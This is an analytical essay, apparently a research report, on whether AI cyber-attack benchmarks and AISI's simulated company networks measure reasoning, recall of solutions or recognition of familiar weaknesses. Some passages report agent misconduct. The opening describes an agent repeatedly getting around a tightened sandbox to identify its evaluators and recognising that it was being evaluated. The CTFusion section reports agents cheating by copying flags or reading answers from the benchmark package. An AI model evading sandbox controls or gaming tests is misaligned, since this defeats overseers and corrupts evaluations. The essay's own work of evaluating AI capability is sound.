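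Two of the agent's conclusions are better evidence of reasoning. A single request returned the names of more than a thousand models that AISI had fine-tuned, and the agent used them to reconstruct an accurate chronology of the institute's research themes. Although the names came from one place, the agent had to combine them, because no single name contains a chronology. The agent also inferred from the nature of its deployment and what it knew of AISI's work that it was inside a sandboxed evaluation.

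After each round the staff tightened the sandbox, and the agent repeatedly found another way to the same information. When they added an intermediary to hide AISI's addresses, the agent bypassed it, connected directly to outside services and read the institute's name from their certificates. The agent might have dropped a plan in response to evidence, but it would also have changed routes if it was working down a list of places where names tend to appear, and the staff were prompting it afresh each time. AISI's summary doesn't mention the agent choosing a test to decide between explanations or ruling out a route without trying it.

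The instructions also make this study weaker evidence about hacking than it first appears. AISI asked for a picture of the environment, so drawing conclusions was the task. In an attack, the agent would have to draw conclusions unprompted and then use them to decide what to do. In this study, the chronology of research themes didn't have to guide any action.

### Whether the written reasoning drove the action

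Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and the trace usually includes it. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which examines the evidence OpenClaw leaves on a computer for investigators, treats this as an advantage because the model's "reasoning process produces forensically recoverable traces". Counting the inferences in those passages would be a convenient way to measure reasoning.

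A sceptic will reply that the written reasoning may not have driven the action. Language models learn from writing in which people give sensible reasons for what they do, so a model can produce such reasons whether or not its action depends on them. Suppose the agent with forty account names has tried thirty-nine of them without comment. Before trying the last, it writes that the technician's account is probably still open because the backup ran last night. The inference is correct, but the agent was about to try that account anyway.

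This is a good objection to counting inferences in the text. It applies less to the four signs, which depend mainly on what the agent had seen and the order in which it acted. If an agent jumps to the fortieth account straight after reading the backup log, that is informative even if the agent writes nothing. The objection applies more strongly when an agent leaves a route untried, because its own explanation may then be the only positive evidence that it considered the route.

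Written reasoning is stronger evidence when it states in advance what the agent will do. An agent might write that if its own account fails, the network is the problem and it will look for a machine in the office. If the account then fails and the agent looks for that machine, the reasoning correctly predicted the action, whereas an explanation written afterwards could have been fitted to any result. Even a correct prediction doesn't prove that the agent would have acted differently without the reasoning, because one run shows only what happened under one set of facts. Evaluators can use Transect, an open-source tool from AISI, to check their interpretation against the transcript. That should catch misreadings, but it can't show whether the reasoning changed what the agent did.

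### Reasoning about hacking and reasoning in general

An agent could show all four signs and still reason well only about hacking. Its training might have included so many accounts of break-ins that it learned which facts to combine in that field, without getting better at, say, tracing a missing payment through a company's books. General reasoning would help with both tasks. Irregular doesn't specify which kind it means. Reasoning about hacking would be enough to support its claim, and enough for most people who want to forecast attacks. Whether the reasoning is general matters to anyone who wants to infer hacking skill from a model's overall progress, or the reverse.

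Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, favours the general reading. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview for its hacking skills, which they attribute to "general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy". When the researchers had models turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks, the earlier Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times.

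In their account of a typical run, the model does something close to reasoning: it reads a program's code, forms a hypothesis about a flaw and runs the program to test it. It found one flaw in the OpenBSD operating system that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. The flaw depended on a missing check that was normally harmless, a second mistake that seemed impossible to trigger, and a quirk in how the program compared very large numbers, which allowed the second mistake to be triggered. To find the flaw, the model had to connect facts about different parts of the code.

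But the researchers organized those runs as an enumeration. They assigned each agent a different file, starting with the files that a model had rated most likely to contain bugs, and made about a thousand runs on OpenBSD for under $20,000 in total. The successful run cost less than $50, but Carlini and colleagues point out that, as in "any search process", nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be. Reasoning took place within each run, and enumeration across runs. The runs looked for software flaws, so they don't show how the model handles leaks and careless settings.

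Even if Anthropic is right about where the skills came from, reasoning is only one of the three improvements it lists. Another is autonomy, which includes keeping track of a long task, and a model that gets better at that will enumerate better too. AISI was more cautious about the origin, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It wrote that *if* hacking skill is a by-product of broader gains, further increases could follow quickly. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* dropped the "if" and presented the by-product claim as AISI's view.

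### What correlations can show

If hacking skill comes from general ability, hacking scores should rise and fall with general scores, but there is little data on this. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks, including CyScenarioBench, into one index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It also has an index of general ability, but the article doesn't report how closely the two correlate.

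Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on the hacking index, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. On Anthropic's own general index, it was 5.8 points above a trend that rises 13.6 points a year, according to figures quoted in a comment on *Over eight months of progress in two*. That is a lead of about five months (5.8 / 13.6 = 0.43 years). The similar leads fit the general reading, but this is a rough comparison of one model on two indices with different trend lines.

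General benchmarks agree closely with one another. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories, though none of its categories is hacking. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.934 over 53 models between Epoch AI's general index and Chatbot Arena, where users vote for which of two answers they prefer. The two rankings are nearly the same even though picking the better answer is very different from solving mathematics problems.

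Hacking scores may well turn out to correlate just as strongly. That still wouldn't reveal what a hacking test measures, for the reason Kearns gives about mathematics tests, and a little algebra makes the point exact. Suppose a test measures enumeration and nothing else. Let each model's enumeration skill be E = g + e and its reasoning skill R = g + r. Here g is whatever larger and newer models gain in both skills, and e and r are unrelated remainders. The correlation between E and R is then

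var(g) / √(var(E) × var(R)).

If g accounts for 80% of the variance in each skill, the correlation between them is 0.80. The test would then track reasoning ability closely even though no agent reasoned in any run. Similarly, shoe size tracks reading scores in a school with pupils of all ages because both increase with age.

The result also depends on which models are compared. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) measured how strongly scores on four general benchmarks correlated in successive periods. The average correlation was 0.90 among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 0.43 among four models from September 2024 onwards, after developers began training models to reason at length. Krakauer accepts that four models are too few to establish the change. But a drop like this would be expected when the models are closer in age and g varies less among them.

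Krakauer separates the statistical fact that scores rise together from the claim that a single ability causes them to. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* makes the same point by imagining two worlds. In one, a single deep ability improves performance on everything. In the other, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them at once because customers want them all. About half the variance in Epoch AI's data lies along one dimension, but benchmark scores would look much the same in either world.

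A low correlation would be more informative, because it would count against the general reading. The nearest evidence comes from small models trained for security. According to *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), a model with 4 billion parameters outperformed much larger general models, such as Mistral Large and DeepSeek-v3, on multiple-choice questions about cyber threats. The *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (2026) describes an 8-billion-parameter model that also competes with far larger ones on security benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model can get a low general score and still be very capable in its own field. So training in security can raise scores on security tests without a matching gain in general ability. However, the tests these small models took mostly measure knowledge, and an agent inside a simulated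 company needs to do more than answer questions.

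## Recalled solutions and recognised weaknesses

Irregular wants to exclude "memorized exploitation patterns". The phrase could mean either recalled solutions or familiar kinds of mistake, but a private environment prevents only the recall of solutions.

Suppose a simulated insurance firm has a device whose forgotten admin page still accepts the factory password. One agent has read a write-up of the exercise and goes straight to the page and logs in. Another agent has never come across the firm, but it sees the manufacturer's name on the login page and tries that manufacturer's factory password. If the designers then move the page and replace the device with one from another manufacturer, the write-up no longer helps the first agent, but the second agent's method still works almost as well as before.

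### What secrecy prevents

Benchmark builders have put most of their effort into preventing recall. *Hackers or Hallucinators?* (2026), a review of automated penetration testing, lists several of their methods. The team behind Cybench chose competition challenges from 2022 to 2024, which were recent at the time. In another benchmark, 73% of the vulnerabilities became public only after GPT-4's training data ended. XBOW, a security company, hired penetration-testing firms to write original challenges and kept them confidential until it released the benchmark. These methods limit what a model could have read about a task before the test, but the weakness inside the task can still be a familiar one. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) also leaves out the recognition of familiar weaknesses, because it contrasts genuine problem-solving only with memorised benchmark artefacts.

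Some builders rewrite old tasks instead of writing new ones. *Capture the Flags* (2026) uses a program that changes a challenge's code without changing what the code does. *VAST* (2026), which describes a system for generating multi-step attack scenarios, treats random changes to surface details as "a mitigation, not proof of contamination resistance". It also warns that new settings can make a benchmark look more varied than it is, so it counts the underlying mechanisms separately from the finished environments. A tester could, for instance, build fifty private companies around the same five mistakes. We would learn more about recognition from the number of distinct mistakes in Irregular's 11 scenarios than from the novelty of the networks.

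| Precaution | Recall of the solution | Looking the solution up during the run | Recognition of the kind of weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| New random flag for each run | Prevents recall of the flag, not of the method | Prevents copying of the flag, not of the method | No effect |
| New names and layout for an old task | Makes it harder | Makes it harder | Little effect |
| Task newer than the training data | Prevents it | No effect once a solution is online | No effect |
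| Task never published | Prevents it | Prevents it | No effect |

### Old competitions and live ones

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tests how much recall matters by comparing AI agents on old and new hacking challenges. The old ones were 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a public collection of competition challenges from 2017 to 2023. For the new ones, the researchers entered agents in five live competitions in July and August 2025, before anyone could have published solutions. They ran GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash in two agent scaffolds, with up to three attempts per task and about $3 for each attempt.

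The agents solved 14.4% of the old tasks on average and 6.3% of the live ones. Each of the three models did at least twice as well on the old tasks. Their training data ran to 2024 or later, and by then many of the old solutions had been online for years.

The live challenges may simply have been harder. Lee and colleagues checked this using the weights that CTFtime, a website that tracks these competitions, assigns to each event. The weights averaged 31.64 for the old competitions and 39.64 for the live ones, so difficulty probably explains some of the gap. But each weight covers a whole competition and is based on participation, placings and a community vote, so it is only a rough guide to the difficulty of individual challenges. Two of the live competitions also had weights of 69.35 and 55, while the other three were all between 24 and 25, below the average for the old ones. Comparing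 agents' results on those three with their results on the old benchmark would be more informative than using the average over all five. If difficulty explained the entire gap, agents should do about as well on both.

If the two sets were equally hard, recall would account for 8.1 of the 14.4 points, or a little over half of the old score. Since the live set was apparently somewhat harder, the true share is probably smaller. Lee and colleagues accept that they can't separate the effect of recall from that of difficulty, and call their analysis suggestive. The published percentages also imply small counts, with each pairing of model and scaffold solving between 9 and 17 of about 176 live challenges.

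Lee and colleagues also told agents not to use any prior knowledge of the assignment and to rely on their own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash in one of the scaffolds, solves fell from 49 to 35 out of 360, or from 13.6% to 9.7%. The researchers take this as a sign that much of the original success came from recalled solutions. I am less sure, because a model has no obvious way to ignore what it has learned when told to. The instruction to avoid "any pre-trained knowledge" could also discourage it from using ordinary security knowledge, and the difference of 14 solves could partly be luck.

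Looking up a solution during the run is a separate problem. When Lee and colleagues added web search to one scaffold, its solves on the old tasks rose from 68 to 130 out of 540 (12.59% to 24.07%), a gain of 62. The logs contained 71 attempts to cheat, 63 by copying a flag from the web and 8 by using a published write-up. One agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the answer from it. Copying could account for the whole gain, although some of the 71 attempts may have failed or involved tasks the agent would have solved anyway. This result shows how easily agents can find a public benchmark's answers, but it doesn't measure how much the models had memorised.

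CTFusion supports Irregular's view that old public tasks can inflate scores. Direct recall of flags may be rare even on public tasks. In *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?*, Milner, Shao and colleagues (2026) attributed only 9 of the 127 flags that first appeared in an agent's reasoning to recall, though a recalled method would be harder to spot than a recalled flag. Lee and colleagues describe their live test as a measure of "genuine capability", but like Irregular, they do not account for the possibility that the weaknesses in new challenges were familiar.

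### New flaws in a browser engine

Recall was also a concern with a much stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that it scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers, OpenAI built an internal version from 20 more recently disclosed, serious flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The internal benchmark's name dates it to June to August 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra ran code of its choosing much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, with far fewer output tokens. It also found two flaws that V8's developers didn't know about and used them in an attack.

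Recall can't explain the results on the two previously unknown flaws, because nobody had published a description of them. It probably doesn't explain the rest either, if the model's training data ended before those flaws were disclosed. Still, this is a company's account of its own model, and the comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol mainly shows that the newer model is better. A test of recall would compare Astra's results on the old flaws with its results on equally difficult new ones.

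The test does little to rule out recognition. Security researchers have published detailed accounts of V8 flaws for years, and a new flaw often resembles an old one. An agent that has learned how attacks on such flaws usually proceed has an advantage even when every flaw is new. Adapting a familiar attack to a new flaw can take reasoning, but we can't judge how much from the date of disclosure. The task also begins with a known software vulnerability, so it provides only indirect evidence about the search for leaks and careless settings in a company.

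### An audit of traces

The most direct evidence on recognition comes from *Watching Agents Work*, Tarun Koyalwar's summary of a talk he gave at the BSides Las Vegas security conference in August 2026. Koyalwar is a researcher at ProjectDiscovery, which makes security-scanning tools and sells an AI agent for testing websites. He read the traces of hacking runs to see how the models found weaknesses and why they stopped, rather than just counting successes.

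Koyalwar's targets came from Argus, a set of 60 small web applications with planted weaknesses. He discarded six broken ones, leaving 54. The agents received no source code or hints, only an instruction that amounted to "go ahead and hack this website". The closed models were Anthropic's, up to Opus 4.8. The open-weight models, which anyone can download, were Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM 5.2. Together, the open-weight models solved 52 of the 54 targets, and the closed models together solved 48. Kimi K3 solved 45. Koyalwar doesn't treat the difference of four between the groups as meaningful, because changes to his harness moved the results by more than that.

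Most of the solves began with a correct guess. The model looked at part of the application and named the exact weakness to test, without first following anything like a penetration tester's procedure. In one case it wrote "this is classic SSRF", meaning server-side request forgery, a weakness that lets an outsider make a server send requests for them. Koyalwar found that these guesses almost always worked, and that guessing was cheaper and faster than systematic exploration. But the post doesn't describe any runs in which an agent had to explore systematically, so the claim about cost is hard to assess.

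The failures support the same conclusion. Koyalwar reasons that if the agents lacked method, most failures should have come from not finding the weakness. He counts one such failure out of 54. In 46 others, the agent attacked the right weakness but couldn't complete the attack. The post doesn't describe the remaining seven.

It is unclear what the 54 counts, because it is also the number of usable targets. Koyalwar says that he read every failure in "the admissible set" by hand, and that more method wouldn't have rescued "the other fifty-three", so he seems to be counting failures. But there must have been more than 54 failures. Kimi K3 failed on 9 targets. Two models from another family solved 32 and 26, so if they faced the same 54 targets, they failed on 22 and 28, which brings the total for these three models alone to 59. Koyalwar must have selected the 54 somehow, and the post doesn't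 give the rule. Underhill (2026), a press report of the talk in *BSides 2026*, uses 54 only as the number of targets.

Some of the failures were surprisingly basic. One agent named the right technique three times over forty turns but did something else each time. Another read the correct server name in a settings file, then sent 24 requests in a row to the wrong server. *Introducing Apex* (2026), from Pensar, the company that built Argus, reports a similar pattern in Pensar's own agent, whose main problem was "last-mile execution". Two companies therefore saw this pattern in different agents, though on the same benchmark.

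The small size of the targets probably explains much of this. Each is a single small application with a planted weakness, so there are few places to look. On the university network of 8,000 hosts, ARTEMIS seemed to have more trouble identifying weaknesses than exploiting them. *PentestEval* (2025) scored models separately on six stages of an attack across 12 scenarios and found them especially weak at gathering possible weaknesses, choosing an attack and writing exploits. Those models were older, so progress may explain part of the contrast. Even so, Koyalwar's single failure of discovery shouldn't be taken as the rate to expect in a simulated company with dozens of servers and an internal wiki.

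### How much the audit can support

Koyalwar published a summary of his conclusions and left the supporting data for the talk. He doesn't report that anyone else independently classified the same traces. His employer has a commercial interest in the subject, although it isn't clear which way that would bias the finding about recognition.

The observations about guessing also rest mainly on open models, which show their full written reasoning. For the closed models, Koyalwar saw only summaries, which left out most of what he needed. Written reasoning doesn't always drive an agent's actions, but an early attack on the right weakness is evidence in itself, whatever the agent wrote.

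Agents in this audit also reached solves in several ways. Half of all solves departed from the designers' intended path, and some used a different exploit altogether. Six challenges revealed the flag without any exploitation, one of them in response to an ordinary purchase. In a subset that Koyalwar checked for side channels, about a quarter of runs got the flag through one. One agent had a working attack by its sixth turn, but found an exposed credential at its eleventh and used that instead. So even when an agent's first guess is correct, the agent may have got the flag another way.

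Koyalwar argues that the models weren't recalling solutions, because every deployment had a new flag. That rules out recalling the flag, but not the method. Pensar released Argus as open source in March 2026, and according to ProjectDiscovery, it comes with a working exploit script for every challenge. A model trained after that date could have had the scripts in its training data. ProjectDiscovery has also seen open models identify XBOW's public challenges and try to download the benchmark's files. So on Argus, some of what looks like recognising a weakness might be recalling the task. A private environment would remove that doubt, which is an advantage of Irregular's approach.

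Koyalwar also makes the larger claim that nobody taught these models to hack and that the ability came from general reading. But he observed only how the models behaved, and leaving methodology out of the prompt doesn't show what their developers included in training. Training on thousands of solved challenges could also produce quick, accurate guesses.

### Guesses, habits and small budgets

A good guesser can score very well without drawing any conclusion about the target. Pensar sorts the weaknesses in Argus into 15 categories. Suppose a target has one weakness and an agent can afford to test three categories thoroughly. If it picks them at random, it succeeds 3/15, or 20%, of the time. Now suppose it recognises the right category at first sight in 80% of cases, and otherwise makes a wrong first choice and picks the next two at random. It then succeeds in

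0.8 + 0.2 × 2/14 = 83%

of cases. A tight budget would exclude the agent that works through everything but leave the one that recognises. Setting a low token budget is therefore not enough to turn an enumeration test into a reasoning test.

An agent's first guess may also come from habit. Milner and colleagues describe a study, CyBiasBench, that recorded 630 sessions with five agents and three targets. Each agent kept to a narrow subset of ten families of attack, however the researchers prompted it. An agent that always tries the same attack first will sometimes be right, and a reader who sees only that trace may think the agent recognised the weakness. Koyalwar's results are hard to explain this way. Only 6 of Argus's 60 challenges involve server-side request forgery, so an agent that always guessed it would be right about 10% of the time, but he found that guesses almost always worked.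 Settling the matter would require a table comparing first guesses with actual weaknesses, which the post doesn't include.

Familiarity may also explain why agents do better on some kinds of weakness than on others. In *Multi-Agent Penetration Testing AI for the Web*, David and Gervais (2025) report that their agent solved 76.9% of XBOW's 104 challenges overall, and all of those that involved a misconfiguration or server-side request forgery. The misconfiguration result is relevant here because simulated companies are full of misconfigurations. Models may recognise misconfigurations especially well, misconfigurations may just be easy to exploit, or the agent's models may have been trained on text about XBOW's challenges, which had been public since 2024. In any of these cases, solving a misconfiguration challenge is weak evidence of reasoning.

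### Knowledge without attack skill

If recognition were all that an agent needed, models that know equally much about security should be about equally good at hacking. The detailed results from Sanz-Gómez and colleagues suggest otherwise. Four models have scores on Cybench's capture-the-flag tasks and on CyberMetric and SecEval, two multiple-choice tests of security knowledge:

| Model | CyberMetric | SecEval | Cybench |
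|---|---|---|---|
| alias1 | 89% | 72% | 31% |
| GPT-5 | 87% | 70% | 28% |
| alias0 | 88% | 78% | 14% |
| Qwen3-32B | 88% | 71% | 10% |

The four models are within two points of one another on CyberMetric, but the best of them on Cybench solved three times as many tasks as the worst. The model with the best SecEval score, alias0, solved fewer than half as many Cybench tasks as alias1. Both belong to Alias Robotics, the company behind the benchmark. GPT-5 scored 61% on a set of questions meant to require reasoning about threat reports, the lowest of the five models tested, but came second of these four on Cybench. Sanz-Gómez and colleagues conclude that security knowledge doesn't imply the ability to attack or defend.

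That conclusion seems right, but it is less clear what the weaker models lack. A multiple-choice question lists the correct answer, whereas an agent looking at a login form has to think of the relevant weakness unprompted. Two models with the same quiz score may therefore differ a great deal in how well they recognise weaknesses. The CyberMetric scores are also so close together that they may not separate models that do differ in knowledge. Koyalwar's failed runs suggest that a model may also know a technique and recognise where it applies, but fail because it carries the technique out carelessly. A low Cybench score could reflect gaps in knowledge, poor recognition or careless execution, as well as poor reasoning.

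### Chess masters and fire commanders

Recognition is a large part of what makes people experts. Many psychologists who study expertise would therefore find it odd that this report has so far treated recognition as a rival to reasoning.

The best-known evidence comes from chess. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked players to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters considered better moves from the start than strong amateurs did, but didn't look much further ahead. William Chase and Herbert Simon followed this up in *Perception in Chess* (1973) by showing players a position for a few seconds and asking them to rebuild it from memory. A master placed far more pieces correctly than a beginner when the position came from a real game, but this advantage largely disappeared when the pieces stood at random. The master's advantage came from having a great many familiar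 arrangements in memory, not from a better memory in general.

Gary Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco interviewed experienced fire commanders for *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (1986) and found something similar. The commanders seldom compared several plans. They saw what kind of fire it was, and a suitable response came to mind. They then imagined carrying it out and changed or dropped it if they foresaw a problem.

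On this view, an agent that looks at a page and immediately thinks of the right weakness is doing what an expert does. Human penetration testers also rely on having seen similar systems before, and nobody discounts their successes for that. Koyalwar likewise calls pattern matching "a skill in its own right". He is surely right if the question is whether a model could help an attacker, since the attacker gets in whether the model recognised the weakness or reasoned its way to it.

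But the same studies show why recognition can't substitute for reasoning in Irregular's argument. Chase and Simon's master lost the advantage when the arrangement was unfamiliar. A scenario modelled on a real incident is like a position from a real game, in that its arrangement is familiar from experience. Success there doesn't show what the agent would do in a company whose mistakes follow no familiar pattern, where reasoning would matter most.

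Besides recognising the situation, the fire commanders checked their plan in their heads before they acted, because a bad plan could kill someone. An agent in a test can usually skip that step and just try the plan on the target. Kimi K3's run over all 54 of Koyalwar's targets cost $24.09, or about 45 cents per target, so a wrong guess costs almost nothing. An agent can therefore succeed by recognising what an expert would, without the expert's judgement. If a wrong guess triggered an alarm that ended the run, the agent would have to work out in advance whether its plan suited this particular company, and success would be better evidence that it had reasoned. Irregular doesn't say whether setting off its monitoring tools has consequences that severe.

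Pensar's own agent shows what can happen when an agent doesn't check what it recognises. Decoys in Argus fooled it twice. On one target, it exploited a real weakness, found a string that looked like a flag and stopped. The string was fake, and getting the real flag required a further step that the agent never attempted.

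## Planted and unplanted routes to the goal

Decoys can fool an agent because it expects to find a flag. In most simulated companies that expectation is correct, because the designers have included a planted path, a deliberate route to the goal. If the solver knows, or can safely assume, that an answer exists and is meant to be found, the test is largely a search for what the designers hid. This objection applies even when no agent has seen the environment before.

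### What a solver can assume

Chess puzzles have the same feature. A player who knows that White can force checkmate in three moves will seriously consider giving up the queen, which the same player might dismiss in a real game. Knowing that a solution exists gives the player a reason to keep looking, even at strange moves, though it doesn't reveal the solution.

Some invented numbers show how much this knowledge is worth to a hacker. Suppose a network has 200 places to look, and one fact in one of them would open the way to the goal. An agent has checked 150 places and found nothing. If the designers planted the fact, it must be in one of the other 50, so the agent should carry on. Now suppose that nobody planted anything, and that only 30% of networks like this one contain such a fact at all. After 150 failures, the chance that this network does is

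(0.3 × 0.25) / (0.3 × 0.25 + 0.7) = 10%.

An attacker facing those odds has to decide whether searching the last 50 places is worth the time and the risk of discovery, or try something else. Deciding well depends on understanding the target. An agent that can count on a planted path doesn't have to make that decision.

Details in a planted network are also more likely to be useful to an attacker. A real company's wiki is full of expired passwords and references to servers that no longer exist. Designers seldom write hundreds of pages of that, so a password on a simulated wiki probably helps an attacker advance. Decoys and clutter make that inference less reliable, but they take work to build. The steps of a planted path also have to connect. AISI has described its ranges as hosts, services and vulnerabilities "arranged into sequential attack chains". When each step visibly succeeds or fails,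 an agent can treat such a chain as a series of short searches.

At least one grading scheme treats planted weaknesses as the easier case. *The offensive frontier AI as the attacker*, by the consulting firm Booz Allen, describes an index whose easy test is to find planted vulnerabilities in a small section of code and whose difficult test is to find new ones in a large section. The ranking seems sensible, but because the tests differ in code size as well as in planting, a gap between the scores wouldn't show which difference mattered.

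An agent can still assume that a path to the goal exists when nobody has planted one, because an instruction to reach a goal suggests that somebody thinks it is reachable. The agent may therefore persist on a network where nobody knows of a route. But it no longer has the designers' help, since nobody has chosen misconfigurations that a solver is likely to know or checked that each one leads to the next.

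### Real networks have mistakes too

Defenders of planted paths can reply that searching for mistakes is the job, because real networks contain them too. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in *Cyber chief* (2026) that cheap technology had left organisations with longstanding weaknesses that AI could uncover. Lin and colleagues planted nothing in their university network, and the professionals still made 69 valid findings. AISI found an unplanted five-step route through its own cloud platform.

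Attackers who don't mind which company they rob can assume that at least one of the companies they try will have a findable route. If 30% of companies have one, an attacker who tries ten has a 1 − 0.7¹⁰ = 97% chance of trying at least one that does. A simulated company with a planted route is a fair model of the companies these attackers succeed in robbing. It is a worse model of a spy's target, because the spy wants one particular company's research and can't move on to the next.

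However, the reply supports the usefulness of these tests, not Irregular's claim about them. If the job is searching, a test of searching is a good test, but success still shows that the agent can search.

Planted paths also make failure easier to interpret. The designers know that a route exists and what its steps are, so they can see where an agent stopped. When an agent fails on a network without a planted path, it may have missed a route, or there may have been none.

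### The Last Ones

AISI's range The Last Ones simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network and has a planted path of 32 steps. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, according to the firm's *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026). AISI wrote at the time that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tooling, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts.

Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range, in April 2026. It succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The same article reports 3 of 10 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which AISI lists as the second model to complete one of its ranges. The improvement between the two versions of Mythos Preview may be real, but ten attempts each are too few to be sure. If both versions were equally good,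 the later one would still get at least six of the nine total successes about 18% of the time.

The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that two later models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5, nearly complete the full simulation.

If each of the 32 steps in The Last Ones visibly works or fails, the number of steps is weak evidence of reasoning. Completing them all does show that a model can keep going and keep track of what it has found.

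### Zero Energy

AISI has since built a range, Zero Energy, without planting a route to the goal. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the first results. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing it, again with help from SpecterOps, and the NCSC reviewed the security architecture.

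Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* describes the design. The company has three separate installations of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing an organisation's accounts and computers. One is for corporate systems, one for management and one for research. Administrators work from a dedicated machine, staff log in through a single sign-on service, and the systems sign or encrypt their internal traffic. Endpoint protection, software that blocks suspicious activity on a computer, runs automatically.

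The agent starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login for the company's domains. Its goal is to take administrative control of the Windows systems in the research domain, which it must prove by recovering the hash (a scrambled form) of the main administrator's password. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI knew of no route to that hash and that the NCSC's review didn't find a complete one.

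| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

A twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an infrastructure problem. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The five hours in the headline is the time of the fastest run, which cost about $50. A typical run took almost three times as long.

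GPT-6.2 Astra won all 12 runs, which a model with a true success rate below 78% would do less than 5% of the time. But every run used the same network with the same flaws, so the results show how reliably the model beats Zero Energy. They are much weaker evidence about the share of other hardened networks it could beat.

GPT-5.6 Sol could get through nearly all of a 32-step planted route, yet it never completed the unplanted one. A model can therefore do well on a planted range while lacking something Zero Energy requires. Sol's failure doesn't show that the missing ability is reasoning, because Sol may instead have lacked the technical skill to get past stronger defences.

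### Hypotheses and experiments

AISI's description of what the models did is the best published evidence that they reasoned. According to the technical report, quoted by Help Net Security, they "formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them", combined findings from different systems, and built or repaired the tools they needed. They drew on protocol analysis, cryptography and operating system internals. AISI adds that none of its earlier ranges had produced this behaviour. It concludes that the models "may possess greater autonomous problem-solving capabilities", as quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

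Combining facts and testing explanations are two signs of reasoning in a trace. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI ran the tests without internet access, so the models couldn't look up a technique when they got stuck.

A sceptic can still describe much of this as enumeration. An agent might work down a list of known weaknesses, hypothesising that a service has one, testing for it, and moving on to the next when the test fails. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, enough for a great many such attempts. The hypotheses are better evidence of reasoning if they depended on facts about this particular network, and if a failed experiment changed what the agent did next. AISI's remark about combining findings across systems suggests that at least some of them depended on such facts. Building a tool is also hard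 to explain by patience alone, though it can show engineering skill without any unusual insight into the target.

Both the Astra models and the range were new, so either could explain the new behaviour. The Astra models may have gained the ability to run experiments, or earlier models may have had it too but not needed it on ranges with a planted mistake at each step. Traces of the Astra models on The Last Ones would help to decide between these explanations. If they ran experiments there as well, the change is probably in the models. If they only went from one planted mistake to the next, a planted range doesn't reveal reasoning even in a model capable of it.

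That second possibility matters for CyScenarioBench. Even if everything AISI writes about the Astra models is right, they may not have reasoned their way through Irregular's scenarios, because an agent that can devise experiments has no reason to do so when it can find a password on the wiki.

### The router error and the missing defenders

Zero Energy had an accidental misconfiguration but no planted one. An error in the range's router let a model make its connections appear to come from inside the network. The model could then reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, from its starting machine without first breaking into the company's outward-facing systems. AISI missed the error when it reviewed the range, according to Diario TI.

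Two descriptions of this error differ in whether they suggest that the models needed skill to exploit it. In the post that Mathur quotes, AISI writes that the models began "from a position of assumed compromise", as if somebody had already let them in. The error would then be a head start that required no skill. Help Net Security's description of the router implies that a model had to disguise where its connections came from, and presumably had to discover that this worked. If so, the models found an unplanted misconfiguration that the range's builders had overlooked, which is the skill that simulated companies are meant to test. It would be useful to know whether the models inferred the error from the network's behaviour or came across it while trying things.

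In either case, the route was shorter than AISI intended. The error probably doesn't explain why the Astra models succeeded and GPT-5.6 Sol failed, since Sol presumably had the same access. But because of the error, nobody has yet shown that the Astra models can enter this network from outside. The models still had no passwords when they reached the internal systems, so they had most of the hardened network left to get through.

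The other caveats, most of them from Help Net Security's summary of AISI's report, affect the interpretation in different ways:

- No security team was watching, human or AI. The models could fail as often as they liked over 15 or 40 hours, provided that the automatic protection didn't stop them.
- A group of Windows protections that includes Credential Guard, which isolates login secrets from the rest of a computer, was off because it didn't work well in the simulation. This may have made it easier to move between machines.
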